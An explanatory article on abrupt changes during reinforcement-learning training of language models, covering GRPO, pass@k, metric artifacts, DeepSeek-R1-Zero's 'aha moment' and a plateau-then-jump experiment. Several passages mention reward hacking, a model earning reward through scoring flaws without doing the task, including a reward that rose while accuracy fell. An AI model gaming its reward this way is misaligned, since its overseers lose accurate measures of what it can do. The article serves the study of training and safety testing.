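# Sudden capability gains during the reinforcement-learning stage of language model training

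## What happens in the reinforcement-learning stage, and what would count as a sudden gain?

Large language models are neural networks that write text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. Developers train them in stages. In the longest stage, the network learns to predict the next token of existing text. Shorter stages follow, and in most leading models one of these is reinforcement learning. The model attempts tasks, a scorer grades the attempts, and the training procedure makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. Researchers have reported abrupt changes within this stage. A model may go from hardly ever solving a task to nearly always solving it, or a trick that earns undeserved high scores may spread through its answers within a few training updates. This matters for safety testing because a test early in the stage may be a poor guide to how the model behaves at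 the end.

A steep curve does not always show a sudden gain. Telling whether it does requires knowing what reinforcement learning does to a model and what the curve plots.

### From pretraining to reinforcement learning

The Allen Institute for AI is one of the few developers that publish their whole training process. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes every training stage for a family of models with 7 and 32 billion weights, the numbers that training adjusts. In the first stage, pretraining, the models learn to predict the next token on up to 5.9 trillion tokens from web crawls, academic PDFs and similar sources. Mid-training continues next-token prediction on 100 billion tokens chosen to strengthen mathematics, code and question answering. The team deliberately included "thinking traces", texts that work through a problem before giving the answer. A short third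 stage extends training to long documents and produces the base model.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) then trains the base model to reproduce example answers. Preference tuning shifts the model towards the better of two answers. The last stage is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR), which scores the model's answers automatically, for example by checking whether the final answer is correct or a test passes.

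Up to and including SFT, the model is trained to predict existing text. *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) trains a one-billion-weight model from mid-training through RLVR. It uses cross-entropy loss for both mid-training and SFT, which penalizes the model for giving the actual next token a low probability. In RLVR, the model instead writes its own attempts, and the only outside information about them is a score.

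The reinforcement-learning stage is short in calendar time. Ettinger and colleagues estimate that their 32-billion-weight model took about 47 days to reach the base model, then about 9 days for SFT, preference tuning and reinforcement learning combined.

The order of the training stages is a convention that keeps changing. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) describes the Tülu 3 recipe of 2024, which ended with a small reinforcement-learning run on about 10,000 prompts. For R1, DeepSeek ran reinforcement learning on reasoning problems until benchmark scores stopped improving. Several developers now train separate specialist models with extensive reinforcement learning, then distil their skills into one final model.

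Some researchers skip SFT and apply reinforcement learning directly to a base model, as DeepSeek did for R1-Zero. This zero-RL set-up suits experiments on sudden change because the model cannot have learned the behaviour in question from fine-tuning examples. It could still have learned it from mid-training data, and Ettinger and colleagues point out that the leading open work on RLVR builds on models whose developers have not disclosed that data.

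### One training step

*DeepSeek-R1* (2025), the Chinese company DeepSeek's report on its reasoning models, describes training in steps of 512 attempts, or rollouts. In each step, the current policy (the model under training, seen as a probability distribution over responses) attempts 32 questions 16 times each. A program then scores the rollouts by comparing final answers with known ones for mathematics problems and running the code against test cases for programming problems. DeepSeek added a second reward, with equal weight, for putting the reasoning and the answer inside prescribed tags.

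A point on an easy question means less than a point on a hard one. Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO), which Shao, Wang and colleagues introduced in *DeepSeekMath* (2024), deals with this by comparing each rollout only with the others on the same question. For rollout i in a group of G, with reward rᵢ, the advantage is

Aᵢ = (rᵢ − mean(r₁, …, r_G)) / std(r₁, …, r_G)

where std is the standard deviation of the group's rewards. Take eight rollouts on one question, two of them correct, with a reward of 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation 0.433. Each correct rollout gets an advantage of 0.75 / 0.433 = 1.73, and each wrong one −0.25 / 0.433 = −0.58.

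The update then changes the weights to make tokens more probable if their rollout had a positive advantage and less probable if it was negative. Clipping limits how much the training objective can improve from changing any one token's probability, and a penalty grows as the model drifts from a reference copy. As Lambert explains, GRPO gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. The update therefore reinforces unnecessary steps in a correct solution as much as the step that solved the problem.

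Now suppose all eight rollouts fail. Every reward equals the mean, every advantage is zero, and the question contributes nothing to the update. The same happens when all eight succeed. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* (2026) uses a recipe with 32 questions and eight rollouts each that filters such groups out. A single success in a group of sixteen, on the other hand, carries an advantage of 3.87, because the small standard deviation magnifies it, so a rare success can begin to feed on itself once it turns up. (Dr. GRPO, a variant that drops the division, would give the same success 0.94.)

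### Ability, frequency and wording

Researchers follow a run through its checkpoints, copies of the model saved at particular steps, and test these on problems kept out of training. The usual yardstick is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts succeeds. If a model solves a problem with probability p on each independent attempt, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem per attempt has a pass@1 of 1% and a pass@100 of 63%. If that chance rises to 50%, pass@1 grows fiftyfold, while pass@100 only rises from 63% to almost 100%. Published curves can be misread because sampling a problem several times doesn't mean the result is pass@k. *Does Scaling Reinforcement Learning Really Require More Training?* samples every problem four times but reports the mean pass rate of single attempts, so one success in four attempts counts as 25% rather than the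 100% it would count as under pass@4.

What a model can do is separate from how often it does it, and either can change while the other stays about the same. A model whose success rate on a task rises from 1% to 50% has become far more reliable at something it could already do. A claim that an ability is new requires evidence that the starting model fails even over very many attempts. That evidence is never quite complete, because a thousand failures in a row are still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success rate of up to 0.3%.

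Reflective markers, words such as "wait" that often introduce a re-check of earlier reasoning, can also become more common without any rise in correct answers. The sudden increase in "wait" that DeepSeek reported for R1-Zero therefore shows a change in how the model writes, but doesn't by itself show that it became more accurate. A change in answer format can similarly look like a gain in ability. *Probe with Participation Trophies* (2026) scores mathematics answers both leniently and under a strict rule that requires a separate answer line. A model that only learns to add this line will score higher under the strict rule.

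That paper also gives a reason to be cautious about flat curves. Two checkpoints of one model both answered 3.5% of the problems correctly before reinforcement learning. Trained with rewards for correct answers, the earlier checkpoint reached 8.5% at best and the later one 55.0%. The training between the two checkpoints had changed how much the model could improve through reinforcement learning without changing its measured success rate.

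The training reward is a worse guide than any of these. It can rise without any gain in ability when the model is reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in the scoring without doing the intended task. *DeepSeek-R1* reports that learned reward models are prone to this, so DeepSeek used fixed rules for reasoning tasks. Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a field manual drawn from small training runs, mentions a reward that climbed for 1,302 steps while accuracy fell. The reward may also stay flat while the model improves. *Maco-RL* (2026) trains a model in four environments and, in three of them, keeps moving on to harder tasks, so gains there show up only on fixed sets of test tasks.

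### A test of suddenness

A sudden gain, then, is a rise that takes a small part of the run compared with the time before it, on a stated measure. To put a number on it, take the total rise, from the starting score to the level at which the curve settles. Let t₁₀ be the step at which the score has covered 10% of that rise, and t₉₀ the step at which it has covered 90%. The test is the ratio

(t₉₀ − t₁₀) / t₁₀

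The ratio is the number of steps a run takes to climb from the 10% mark to the 90% mark, divided by the number it takes to reach the 10% mark. A straight line has a ratio of 8, whatever its slope, because it spends 80% of its length between the two marks and 10% before them. A curve that climbs at once and then levels off has a higher ratio, around 20 for the common exponential shape. A run that needs 900 steps to reach the 10% mark and another 45 to reach the 90% mark has a ratio of 0.05. A ratio below 1 means that the climb between the marks took fewer steps than the wait before it. There is no agreed cut-off for a sudden gain, so it is sensible to report the ratio and let readers judge.

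A plateau and jump is a long period of near-zero reward followed by a fast rise. Some papers call this grokking, but that word originally described a network whose test accuracy rises sharply long after it has fitted its training data perfectly, as Jeffares and van der Schaar recount in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable* (2025). For a behaviour such as a particular exploit, the useful measure is the onset, the first training step at which the behaviour passes a stated frequency. Studies use different thresholds, so an onset means little unless its threshold is given.

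Because the ratio compares two parts of the same run, it does not matter if one laboratory uses 512 rollouts per step and another uses 256. However, a run that improves steeply from its first step counts as gradual, since there is almost no earlier period to compare against. This seems acceptable, because the improvement is fast learning that anyone testing the early checkpoints would have noticed.

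Noise is a bigger problem. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) tracks two reinforcement-learning runs with a quick 19-problem test. Scores never fell below 14 and in places held at 18 or more, but they fluctuated between neighbouring checkpoints, even though these runs were stable by the team's standards. Each problem is worth about five percentage points, so one high score does not count as a gain, though several in a row may. Scores can also fall after peaking. All four benchmarks in *Maco-RL* peaked at step 130 or 150 of the first 200, so anyone computing the ratio has to state whether "total rise" is measured to the peak or to the end. Curves also can't show how quickly a score rose between two checkpoints. With 19 checkpoints over 1,950 steps, as in one of the coding runs above, a jump lasting five steps could look the same as one lasting ninety.

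Studies of model size have used another index, the emergence score, which divides the total rise by the typical change between neighbouring points. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, objects that four models scoring 5%, 10%, 20% and 90% get only 8.5 on this index, below the cut-off in use, despite the evident leap to 90%. Within a training run, the index would instead overstate gains. Most checkpoints on a long plateau differ only by noise, so the typical change is tiny and dividing by it gives almost any later rise a very high score.

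### When the scoring makes the jump

A curve can pass the test for a sudden gain mostly because of how solutions are scored. Suppose a solution has ten steps and counts as correct only if all ten are right. If each step is right with probability p, independently of the others, the whole solution is right with probability p¹⁰, which stays near zero until p is high and then rises steeply.

| Accuracy on each step | Steps right on average, out of ten | Whole solution right |
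|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 5.0 | 0.1% |
| 0.60 | 6.0 | 0.6% |
| 0.70 | 7.0 | 2.8% |
| 0.80 | 8.0 | 11% |
| 0.90 | 9.0 | 35% |
| 0.95 | 9.5 | 60% |
| 0.99 | 9.9 | 90% |

A modest rise in per-step accuracy, from 0.80 to 0.95, lifts full success on the ten-step task from 11% to 60%. Suppose, as an idealised case, that per-step accuracy climbs in a straight line from 0.50 to 1.00 over 500 training updates, which gives a ratio of 8. Full success on the ten-step task then reaches 10% at about update 295 and 90% at about update 490, for a ratio of 0.66. For a hundred-step task, it reaches those levels at about updates 477 and 499. The ratio is then 0.05, the same as in the 900-step plateau above, even though per-step accuracy rose steadily throughout.

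Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo first made this argument in full in 2023, in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* They studied models of different sizes, among which earlier researchers had seen abilities appear abruptly as size increased. The GPT-3 family, for example, seemed to acquire four-digit addition abruptly when answers were scored by exact match. When Schaeffer and colleagues counted wrong tokens in the same outputs instead, performance improved smoothly with size. They also enlarged the test, because a test with N problems cannot register a success rate between zero and 1/N. On the larger test, even the small models scored above chance. An earlier researcher had labelled emergent abilities by hand in BIG-Bench, a large collection of tasks for language models. Over 92% of these abilities appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

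The effect does not need many steps. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a benchmark records only whether a hidden score exceeds a threshold, so the result can flip from 0 to 1 while the hidden score rises gradually. Grokking may also look sudden because of the metric. Jeffares and van der Schaar cite work in which its striking appearance often comes from plotting accuracy, while plots of the loss are much less remarkable.

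Several replies have shown that a continuous scale does not remove every jump. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) scored pretraining checkpoints on multiple-choice exams by the probability they gave to the right option, instead of by accuracy. Performance still began to improve only once the pretraining loss had fallen below a certain value. *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025) trained models on addition from different random starting points and scored them by the loss on their worst token, which is continuous. The models still fell into two clusters, although a worst-token score is a weakest-link measure and so a less neutral choice than an average. *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models* (2025) looks for breaks that occur at the same moment in several continuous measures and so are harder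 to attribute to any one of them.

These replies concern next-token training. Schaeffer and colleagues argued that some claimed jumps were products of the analysis, without denying that real ones could exist. The practical lesson for a reinforcement-learning run is to score the same rollouts again with partial credit. If the jump disappears, the all-or-nothing score produced it, and if it remains, the evidence for a change inside the model is stronger but not conclusive.

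Sometimes the objection is correct but doesn't matter, because only full success is useful. A proof with one false line proves nothing, and an attacker who completes nine of the ten steps needed for a break-in does not get in. For such tasks, a rise in full success from 11% to 60% is a real jump even though its cause is gradual. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) makes a related point: whether a gain is a "mirage" depends partly on what the metric means for mastery of the task, not just on its mathematical form. A partial-credit score can still give warning in these cases, since per-step accuracy will have been climbing for a long time before full success rises sharply.

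In RLVR, an all-or-nothing threshold affects training as well as measurement, a complication that the debate over model size did not have. *Mechanistically Interpreting the Role of Sample Difficulty in RLVR for LLMs* (2026) gives the reward that many runs use: 1 if the checker accepts the final answer, 0 otherwise. That reward is used to compute the advantage, and so affects the weight updates. On the ten-step task, with per-step accuracy at 0.50, fewer than 2% of groups of sixteen rollouts contain a complete success. At 0.80, 84% of groups contain one. The model learns nothing from groups without a success, so changing the chart's scale afterwards can't remove the threshold's effect on the curve.

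## What changed during DeepSeek-R1-Zero's training, and did reinforcement learning create it?

The best-known report of a sudden change during reinforcement learning concerns DeepSeek-R1-Zero. DeepSeek trained it by zero-RL from DeepSeek-V3-Base, which has 671 billion weights. The run had 10,400 steps and took about 198 hours on 512 GPUs. It went through the training questions 1.6 times, with 16 attempts at each question per pass, so the model attempted each question about 26 times on average.

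### Accuracy and response length

*DeepSeek-R1* reports that accuracy on AIME 2024, a 30-problem American mathematics competition for high-school students, rose from 15.6% to 77.9% over the run. Both scores are pass@1, averaged over repeated samples. When the most common answer among many samples was used for each problem, the trained model scored 86.7%, or 26 of the 30 problems. The two pass@1 scores come from the start and end of the run, so they do not show how quickly accuracy rose, although DeepSeek calls the rise a jump.

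On MATH, a larger benchmark with five levels of difficulty, accuracy at levels 1 to 3 quickly reached 90% to 95% and stayed there. Over the run, accuracy rose from about 78% to 95% at level 4 and from about 55% to 90% at level 5. Easier problems reached high accuracy first, which suggests gradual improvement, although an average over hundreds of problems could hide abrupt changes on single ones. Memorised answers are unlikely to explain much of the gain, because R1-Zero also scored 88.1% on the 2024 Chinese high-school olympiad, which took place after the base model's knowledge cutoff.

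The starting score of 15.6% probably understates what the base model could do. A base model continues text, so it may ramble or leave out the final answer when given a question. DeepSeek-V3, which the company made from the same base model with SFT and reinforcement learning, scores 39.2% on the same test. In *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) found that Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a base model from Alibaba, scored 0.0% on MATH-500, a selection of 500 MATH problems, with the prompt that DeepSeek used for R1-Zero, but 69.0% when given only the question. Some of the rise in a zero-RL run therefore probably comes from learning to answer in the expected form.

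Responses also grew from hundreds of tokens to thousands. DeepSeek attributes this growth solely to the model's own adaptation, but the training details in *DeepSeek-R1* include an outside cause. DeepSeek cut rollouts off at 32,768 tokens until step 8,200, then doubled the limit to 65,536. It states that accuracy and response length jumped at that step as a result, and this is the only accuracy jump it ties to a particular step.

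A length limit could have this effect because a rollout that reaches it stops before its final answer and so cannot earn the reward for a correct one. Under the old limit, an attempt that needed 40,000 tokens failed however good its reasoning was, and GRPO made its tokens less likely. Under the new limit, the same attempt could finish and earn a reward. Raising the limit would also increase the average length before any further learning. If one rollout in ten hit the old limit and would otherwise have run to 45,000 tokens, the average would rise by about 1,200 tokens.

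The earlier growth in length may also have had more than one cause. Liu and colleagues point out that the original GRPO divides each rollout's contribution to the update by the rollout's length. If two wrong answers both have an advantage of −0.58, each token gets a push of −0.00058 in a 1,000-token answer but only −0.000058 in a 10,000-token answer. Training discourages the long wrong answer less, so wrong answers tend to get longer. Among correct answers, the same division favours short ones. Dr. GRPO removes both this division and the division by the standard deviation. With Dr. GRPO, wrong answers stopped growing progressively longer and benchmark performance held up. How far the bias affected R1-Zero is uncertain, because the objective printed in *DeepSeek-R1* treats each response as a whole and shows no division by length.

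### What DeepSeek called the "aha moment"

DeepSeek uses the phrase "aha moment" both for a passage in one response and for the increased use of the word "wait" over the training run. The passage comes from a single sample by a version of R1-Zero that the company describes only as intermediate. The problem asks for the sum of the real solutions of √(a − √(a + x)) = x, where a is greater than 1. The model squares both sides, rearranges and squares again to get a fourth-degree equation. It later writes "Wait, wait. Wait. That's an aha moment I can flag here" and returns to the original equation. The new attempt starts with the same squaring, and the printed excerpt ends before any answer. The sample shows that the model could interrupt itself and start over, but not how often this happened, when it began or whether it helped.

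To measure how often reflective words appeared, DeepSeek had three experts list ten: "wait", "mistake", "however", "but", "retry", "error", "verify", "wrong", "evaluate" and "check". The count of these words gradually rose to between five and seven times its starting level. But the responses also became much longer, which would raise the count even if the words became no more frequent. Kou, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *Inherited, Not Invented*, a study of where reasoning models get the word "wait", note that DeepSeek did not adjust its counts for length. They applied the same list to a zero-RL run from the Olmo 3 base model and found that the rate rose from 13.7 to 25.8 per 1,000 tokens, slightly less than double. If the rate rose by a similar factor in R1-Zero, most of the five- to sevenfold increase came from longer responses.

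By contrast, the word "wait" was nearly absent early in the run, appeared occasionally between steps 4,000 and 7,000, and spiked after step 8,000. DeepSeek infers that the model learns particular forms of reflection at particular stages of training.

The spikes in "wait" began at almost the same point as the new length limit. The longest attempts probably contain the most re-checking, so letting them run longer would immediately raise the raw count of "wait", and rewarding those that now finish would raise it further. DeepSeek credits the new limit with the jumps in accuracy and length but does not say the same of "wait". The date given for the spikes, "after step 8,000", leaves open whether they began in the 200 steps before the change, in which case the new limit cannot have started them. Nor can it explain the occasional uses of "wait" between steps 4,000 and 7,000. Testing whether the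 new limit caused the spikes would require a second run, continued from the same checkpoint under the old limit.

How sudden the rise was, measured by the ratio of climb to wait introduced above, also depends on those occasional uses. If the count reached 10% of its total rise only at step 8,000, the ratio is at most 0.3, because the run ended 2,400 steps later. If it reached 10% at step 4,000, the ratio could be as high as 1.6. A sudden change in wording is plausible, but this record doesn't link it to a sudden gain in accuracy.

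### Reflection before reinforcement learning

Liu and colleagues tested DeepSeek-V3-Base, the model from which R1-Zero was trained, to see whether it reflected on its work before any reinforcement learning. They gave it 500 questions from the MATH training set with the R1-Zero prompt and found a fair amount of self-reflection. In a response about Pascal's triangle, the model wrote "Wait, I'm overthinking. Let's try again." In another, it wrote "Aha!" before applying a trigonometric identity. Nearly all the base models they tested, from the Qwen2.5, Llama and DeepSeek families, showed similar behaviour. DeepSeek-V3-Base was the least inclined of the group to answer a question without a prompt template, which suggests that it had seen little chat-style training data.

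DeepSeek's account of the pretraining data fits this finding. The company used web pages and e-books and did not deliberately add synthetic text, but it noticed that some pages contained many answers written by OpenAI's models. It also says the mathematics and code in the data exposed the base model to a lot of worked reasoning. According to DeepSeek, the base model generates plausible solutions, and reinforcement learning finds and strengthens the good ones.

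Reflection in the base model is consistent with a word count for "wait" that starts near zero. Liu and colleagues searched for several keywords, not just "wait", and a word that appears in a handful of 500 responses would barely be visible on a chart scaled to its later frequency.

Reflection is harder to count than words. Liu and colleagues checked a keyword search against a language model's judgements, but such judgements can be badly wrong. Kou and colleagues had a panel of experts label 60 sentences from the Olmo 3 base model and a late checkpoint of its zero-RL run, without telling them which sentences came from which. By the panel's labels, the share of sentences that revised an earlier step rose from 1.3% to 15.9%. By the labels of one of two language-model judges, it fell from 26.0% to 12.9%, because that judge labelled sentences from the base model as revisions when the panel did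 not. An error of that kind would make a base model look more reflective than it is. The panel's result also suggests that reinforcement learning made re-checking itself more common in Olmo 3, not just the words associated with it. But the sample was small, and the 95% interval for the later figure runs from 4.4% to 36.0%.

In *Logic-RL*, Xie, Gao and colleagues (2025) looked for a sudden onset of reflection in their own training run. They trained a model with 7 billion weights on fewer than 5,000 puzzles about islanders who either always tell the truth or always lie. By step 10, the model was already reflecting, exploring alternatives and verifying its results. Words such as "check" and "verify" became more common slowly, without jumps, over the first 1,800 steps. Responses lengthened almost linearly from about 500 tokens to 2,000 over the first 1,000 steps. The model's average accuracy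 on the puzzles rose from 19% to 89% over the full 3,600 steps. Xie and colleagues conclude that reinforcement learning probably involves no sudden "aha moment".

That conclusion is weaker for zero-RL than for later training, because the main run started from an instruction-tuned model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct-1M, which may have learned to check its work from fine-tuning examples. Xie and colleagues found almost identical curves for accuracy, length and reward when they started from a base model. This makes a hidden jump in that setting less likely, but it does not rule out a jump in the use of the words themselves.

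R1-Zero reflected more often than its base model on the same MATH questions, but Liu and colleagues found that reflection was not necessarily associated with higher accuracy. In Xie and colleagues' run, responses containing "verify" or "re-evaluate" received higher rewards than those without, while responses containing "recheck" received lower ones. These comparisons are weak evidence of whether reflection improves answers, because a model may re-check more on hard problems, which it is also more likely to get wrong.

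Reflection can also occur without the human-sounding voice of R1-Zero's passage. In *Understanding Aha Moments*, Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025) note that the puzzle-trained model corrected itself without ever mentioning an "aha moment". They also found that models distilled from R1 tended to begin sentences with words like "Wait", "Hmm" and "Okay", while ordinary instruction-tuned models more often began them with words like "First" and "According". The distilled models had learned from text that R1 wrote, so their voice came from training data.

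### Where "wait" comes from

Kou and colleagues tested whether this is the usual route. They compared 120 models, mostly on MATH-500, and counted "wait" as near absent if a model used it less than once per 20,000 tokens. Eighteen of the models were trained with zero-RL from base models that lacked the word. Across these runs, accuracy rose by a median of 42.9 percentage points, and "wait" stayed near absent in 17 of them.

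| Training route | Models that write "wait" afterwards | Median uses per 1,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Zero-RL, base model lacks the word | 1 of 18 | 0 |
| Fine-tuning on written reasoning, base model lacks the word | 13 of 14 | 3.54 |
| Post-training, base model already writes the word | 9 of 9 | 3.77 |
| Reinforcement learning on a model that already writes the word | 9 of 9 | 4.23 |

Two models trained from the same base model, Qwen2.5-32B, reached similar accuracy on MATH-500 but differed greatly in how often they wrote "wait". Open-Reasoner-Zero, a zero-RL model, went from 10.8% to 91.4% and wrote the word four times in about 2.4 million tokens. A model fine-tuned on R1's written reasoning reached 89.5% and wrote it 3.25 times per 1,000 tokens.

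Kou and colleagues scored Qwen2.5-Math-7B at 16.9% before reinforcement learning and 76.0% after it. In Liu and colleagues' prompt tests, the same base model scored 69.0% when given only the question. The two teams sampled differently, so the comparison is rough, but most of the gain may come from learning to answer in the right form. This weakens the run as evidence that a model can learn to reason much better without the word "wait", but it doesn't affect the finding about the word itself.

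Kou and colleagues included a released model only if it reached at least half of its published accuracy in their own tests and had fewer than 20% of its responses cut off. Without that rule, the result is 22 of 23 instead of 17 of 18. They also classified each run by its final checkpoint, which matters more for a study of sudden change because it can miss behaviour that comes and goes during training. For example, their own run on Qwen3-4B-Base reached 0.08 uses per 1,000 tokens at steps 100 and 200, above the threshold, but ended at 0.03 and counted as near absent.

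These models may have used other words when they reflected. Kou and colleagues found no sign that "hmm", "hold on" or "let me check" replaced "wait". In their runs on Qwen2.5-Math, nearly all the remaining sentence openers on their list were "however". But a re-check can begin with "however", or with no marker at all, so the absence of "wait" doesn't prove that the models weren't reflecting.

The exception among the 18 is General-Reasoner, built on Qwen3-4B-Base. The base model wrote "wait" once in 434,190 tokens. After zero-RL, the model wrote it 0.29 times per 1,000 tokens, mostly at the start of sentences that corrected an earlier step. Even using the top of the 95% interval for the starting rate, the word became more than twenty times as common. After training with the same recipe, the larger Qwen3-14B-Base wrote it 0.04 times per 1,000 tokens, just under the threshold. Kou and colleagues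 suspect that the smaller base model already had a latent tendency to write "wait", since Qwen3's pretraining included a stage with extra reasoning and synthetic data. Nobody outside Alibaba can check whether that data contains this kind of written reasoning.

Reinforcement learning can make a model use "wait" more often if the base model already uses it. The Olmo 3 base model, which acquired the word in mid-training, wrote it about 5 times per 1,000 tokens. During the released zero-RL run, the rate climbed to 17.0 at step 1,900 and ended at 12.4. Zero-RL on MiMo-7B, a base model from Xiaomi, raised the rate from 4.95 to 6.62. The training recipe also matters. Kou and colleagues trained the same Olmo 3 base model with GRPO and no penalty for drifting from the reference copy. After 400 steps, the rate had fallen to 0.81 times its starting value, whereas in the released run it had risen to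 1.58 times by then.

During the Olmo 3 run, the share of "wait"s followed by a comma fell from 88.9% to 37.5%, mostly between steps 1,000 and 1,900. Kou and colleagues describe this as a change of level rather than a steady trend, although they tested only one checkpoint in between. Chains such as "Wait, wait" rose from 118 to 213 per 1,000 uses of the word. The three consecutive "wait"s in DeepSeek's sample may therefore reflect a common drift in style under reinforcement learning.

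An experiment with planted errors showed that more than style was changing. Kou and colleagues gave Olmo 3 checkpoints the beginning of a solution, either correct or with one arithmetic error inserted, and recorded whether "wait" appeared within the next two sentences. With the base model, it appeared after 47.1% of the faulty beginnings and 19.9% of the correct ones. At the end of the zero-RL run, it appeared after 73.7% and 25.4%. The word had become a somewhat better sign of an error, although it also appeared more often when there was none. Hard questions attract more re-checking, but the test avoids this problem by comparing matched beginnings. It covers only simple arithmetic errors.

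Reinforcement learning can also remove the word "wait". Kou and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B on 512 correct solutions whose sentences opened with "Wait", after which the model used the word 7.5 times per 1,000 tokens. After 400 steps of GRPO, the word did not appear once in about 3 million tokens, and accuracy had risen from 41.0% to 77.6%. As with R1-Zero, a length limit was a possible cause. Almost half of the fine-tuned model's responses reached the limit of 3,072 tokens and received no reward, so training favoured shorter responses. Kou and colleagues repeated the experiment with a limit of 8,192 tokens, and the word still almost disappeared.

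These opposite outcomes are compatible with GRPO, which gives every token in a rollout the same advantage. "Wait" should therefore become more common if it tends to occur in successful attempts and less common if it tends to occur in failed ones. In the Olmo 3 base model, the word often came before a useful check. In the fine-tuned model, it may have been little more than a way to start a sentence. Kou and colleagues do not determine how much of the difference comes from the word's origin and how much from the training recipe.

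R1-Zero resembles General-Reasoner more than it resembles the other 17 runs. R1-Zero's base model seldom wrote "wait", but the word became common during training. Most likely, reinforcement learning amplified this rare habit and the new length limit added to the late spike. The evidence is indirect, because the reinforcement-learning runs in the study used models of at most 32 billion weights, about a twentieth of R1-Zero's size.

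### Does reinforcement learning add ability?

Researchers also disagree about whether accuracy gains from reinforcement learning come from solving new problems or only from more reliably solving those the base model could sometimes solve. In *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) compared base models with their RLVR-trained versions by pass@k. The trained models scored higher when k was small, but the base models caught up and then overtook them as k grew. Kou and colleagues cite this and two other studies as evidence that verifiable rewards mostly sharpen existing capability.

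To see how the curves can cross, suppose a base model has a 2% chance of solving each problem in a hard set per attempt. After training, it has a 90% chance per attempt on 60% of the problems and no chance on the rest.

| Attempts per problem (k) | Base model, pass@k | Trained model, pass@k |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 54% |
| 8 | 15% | 60% |
| 64 | 73% | 60% |
| 256 | 99% | 60% |

The trained model is 27 times better for someone who wants one good answer, but the base model matches it at about 46 attempts and is better for someone who can generate hundreds of answers and check them automatically. If real training works this way, testers could sample the base model many times to learn in advance which tasks might show a steep rise in pass@1.

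When k is large, some correct answers will be lucky guesses. Every AIME answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so 1,000 random guesses would include the right one 63% of the time. A base model's success at large k is therefore convincing only if its reasoning is also sound. Lucky guesses are less of a problem in programming tasks with thorough tests.

Nvidia researchers replied in *ProRL* (2025) that earlier runs had been too short and too narrow to reveal new abilities. They trained a small model for more than 2,000 steps on mathematics, code, science and logic puzzles, and periodically reset the reference copy so that the model could keep moving away from its starting point. The trained model outperformed the starting model over a wide range of k, including on some tasks where the starting model failed every attempt. However, the starting model had already learned from R1's written reasoning,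 so the result concerns what prolonged training adds after distillation, rather than what it adds to a base model.

A model that fails 256 times in a row could also have a success rate of up to 1.2%. At that rate, a long training run on thousands of similar puzzles would produce some successes and could amplify them. The difference between a very rare ability and a new one matters for forecasting, because only the rare one can show up in tests of the starting model. For most practical purposes the difference may matter little, since a user who tries the starting model a few times would see neither.

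R1-Zero's training run was long compared with others in this debate, and DeepSeek replaced its reference copy every 400 steps. Its published scores are compatible with either view. The base model's 15.6% on AIME 2024 could mean that it had a 15.6% chance on each of the 30 problems, in which case 64 attempts per problem would solve nearly all of them. It could also mean that the model was nearly certain to solve five problems and had no chance on the other 25, in which case extra attempts would solve almost no additional problems. The trained model's majority vote was right on 26. Finding out how many of those 26 the base model could already solve would require sampling DeepSeek-V3-Base many times on each problem and checking the reasoning as well as the answers.

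## When does reinforcement learning produce a long plateau followed by a jump?

Mathematics benchmarks are poorly suited to detecting new abilities, because few people outside a developer know what its base model's pretraining data contained. *RL Grokking Recipe* (Sun, Cao and colleagues, 2025) avoids this problem by using DELTA, a benchmark of newly invented programming tasks. The tasks are grouped into families built from templates, so problems within a family have similar solutions. On one family, a model started with no successes and went through hundreds of training steps in which almost every attempt failed, then learned to solve nearly all the problems.

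### A task the model had never solved

The family comes from Manufactoria, a 2010 Flash game about factories that sort robots. Each robot carries a string of coloured tape. A "puller" removes the colour at the front and routes the robot by that colour, and a "painter" adds a colour at the end. Sun and colleagues created a new text syntax for these factories and new puzzles. The original game's solutions existed only as images on old websites. In the HAS family, the model has to write a factory that accepts robots whose tape contains a given sequence, such as red, yellow, yellow, and rejects all others.

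The starting model, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, has 4 billion weights and had already been instruction-tuned, so this was not zero-RL. It failed all 128 attempts at each of the 100 HAS test problems. Even with 12,800 failures and no successes, its average success rate could still be as high as about 0.02%, at 95% confidence.

Sun and colleagues trained the model with GRPO on 742 other HAS problems, using 48 problems per step and 16 attempts at each. They tried three reward schemes. The first was a binary reward of 1 if a program passed every test case and 0 otherwise. Training stalled, as one would expect when all 16 attempts fail on nearly every problem.

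The second scheme gave partial credit, equal to the share of test cases the program passed. This reward rose at first but levelled off after about 100 steps, with fewer than 0.01% of programs passing every test. This may be because a bad program can earn a lot of partial credit on these tasks. For example, a factory that rejects every robot passes all the test cases that call for rejection.

The third scheme used partial credit as a warm-up and then switched to the binary reward. The share of full passes stayed below 1% for about 450 steps, then rose abruptly to nearly 100%. The trained model could solve the whole test set.

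The plateau lasted 450 steps, so a team that stopped at step 400 would have reported that the method didn't work. At 768 attempts per step, 450 steps come to about 346,000 attempts, or roughly 470 for each training problem. If only 0.01% of attempts succeed, a full pass occurs about once every 13 steps.

Sun and colleagues report the length of the plateau but show the climb only as a curve. If the climb took 45 steps, the ratio of climb to plateau would be about 0.1. They describe a sudden leap, which suggests a low ratio but doesn't determine its value.

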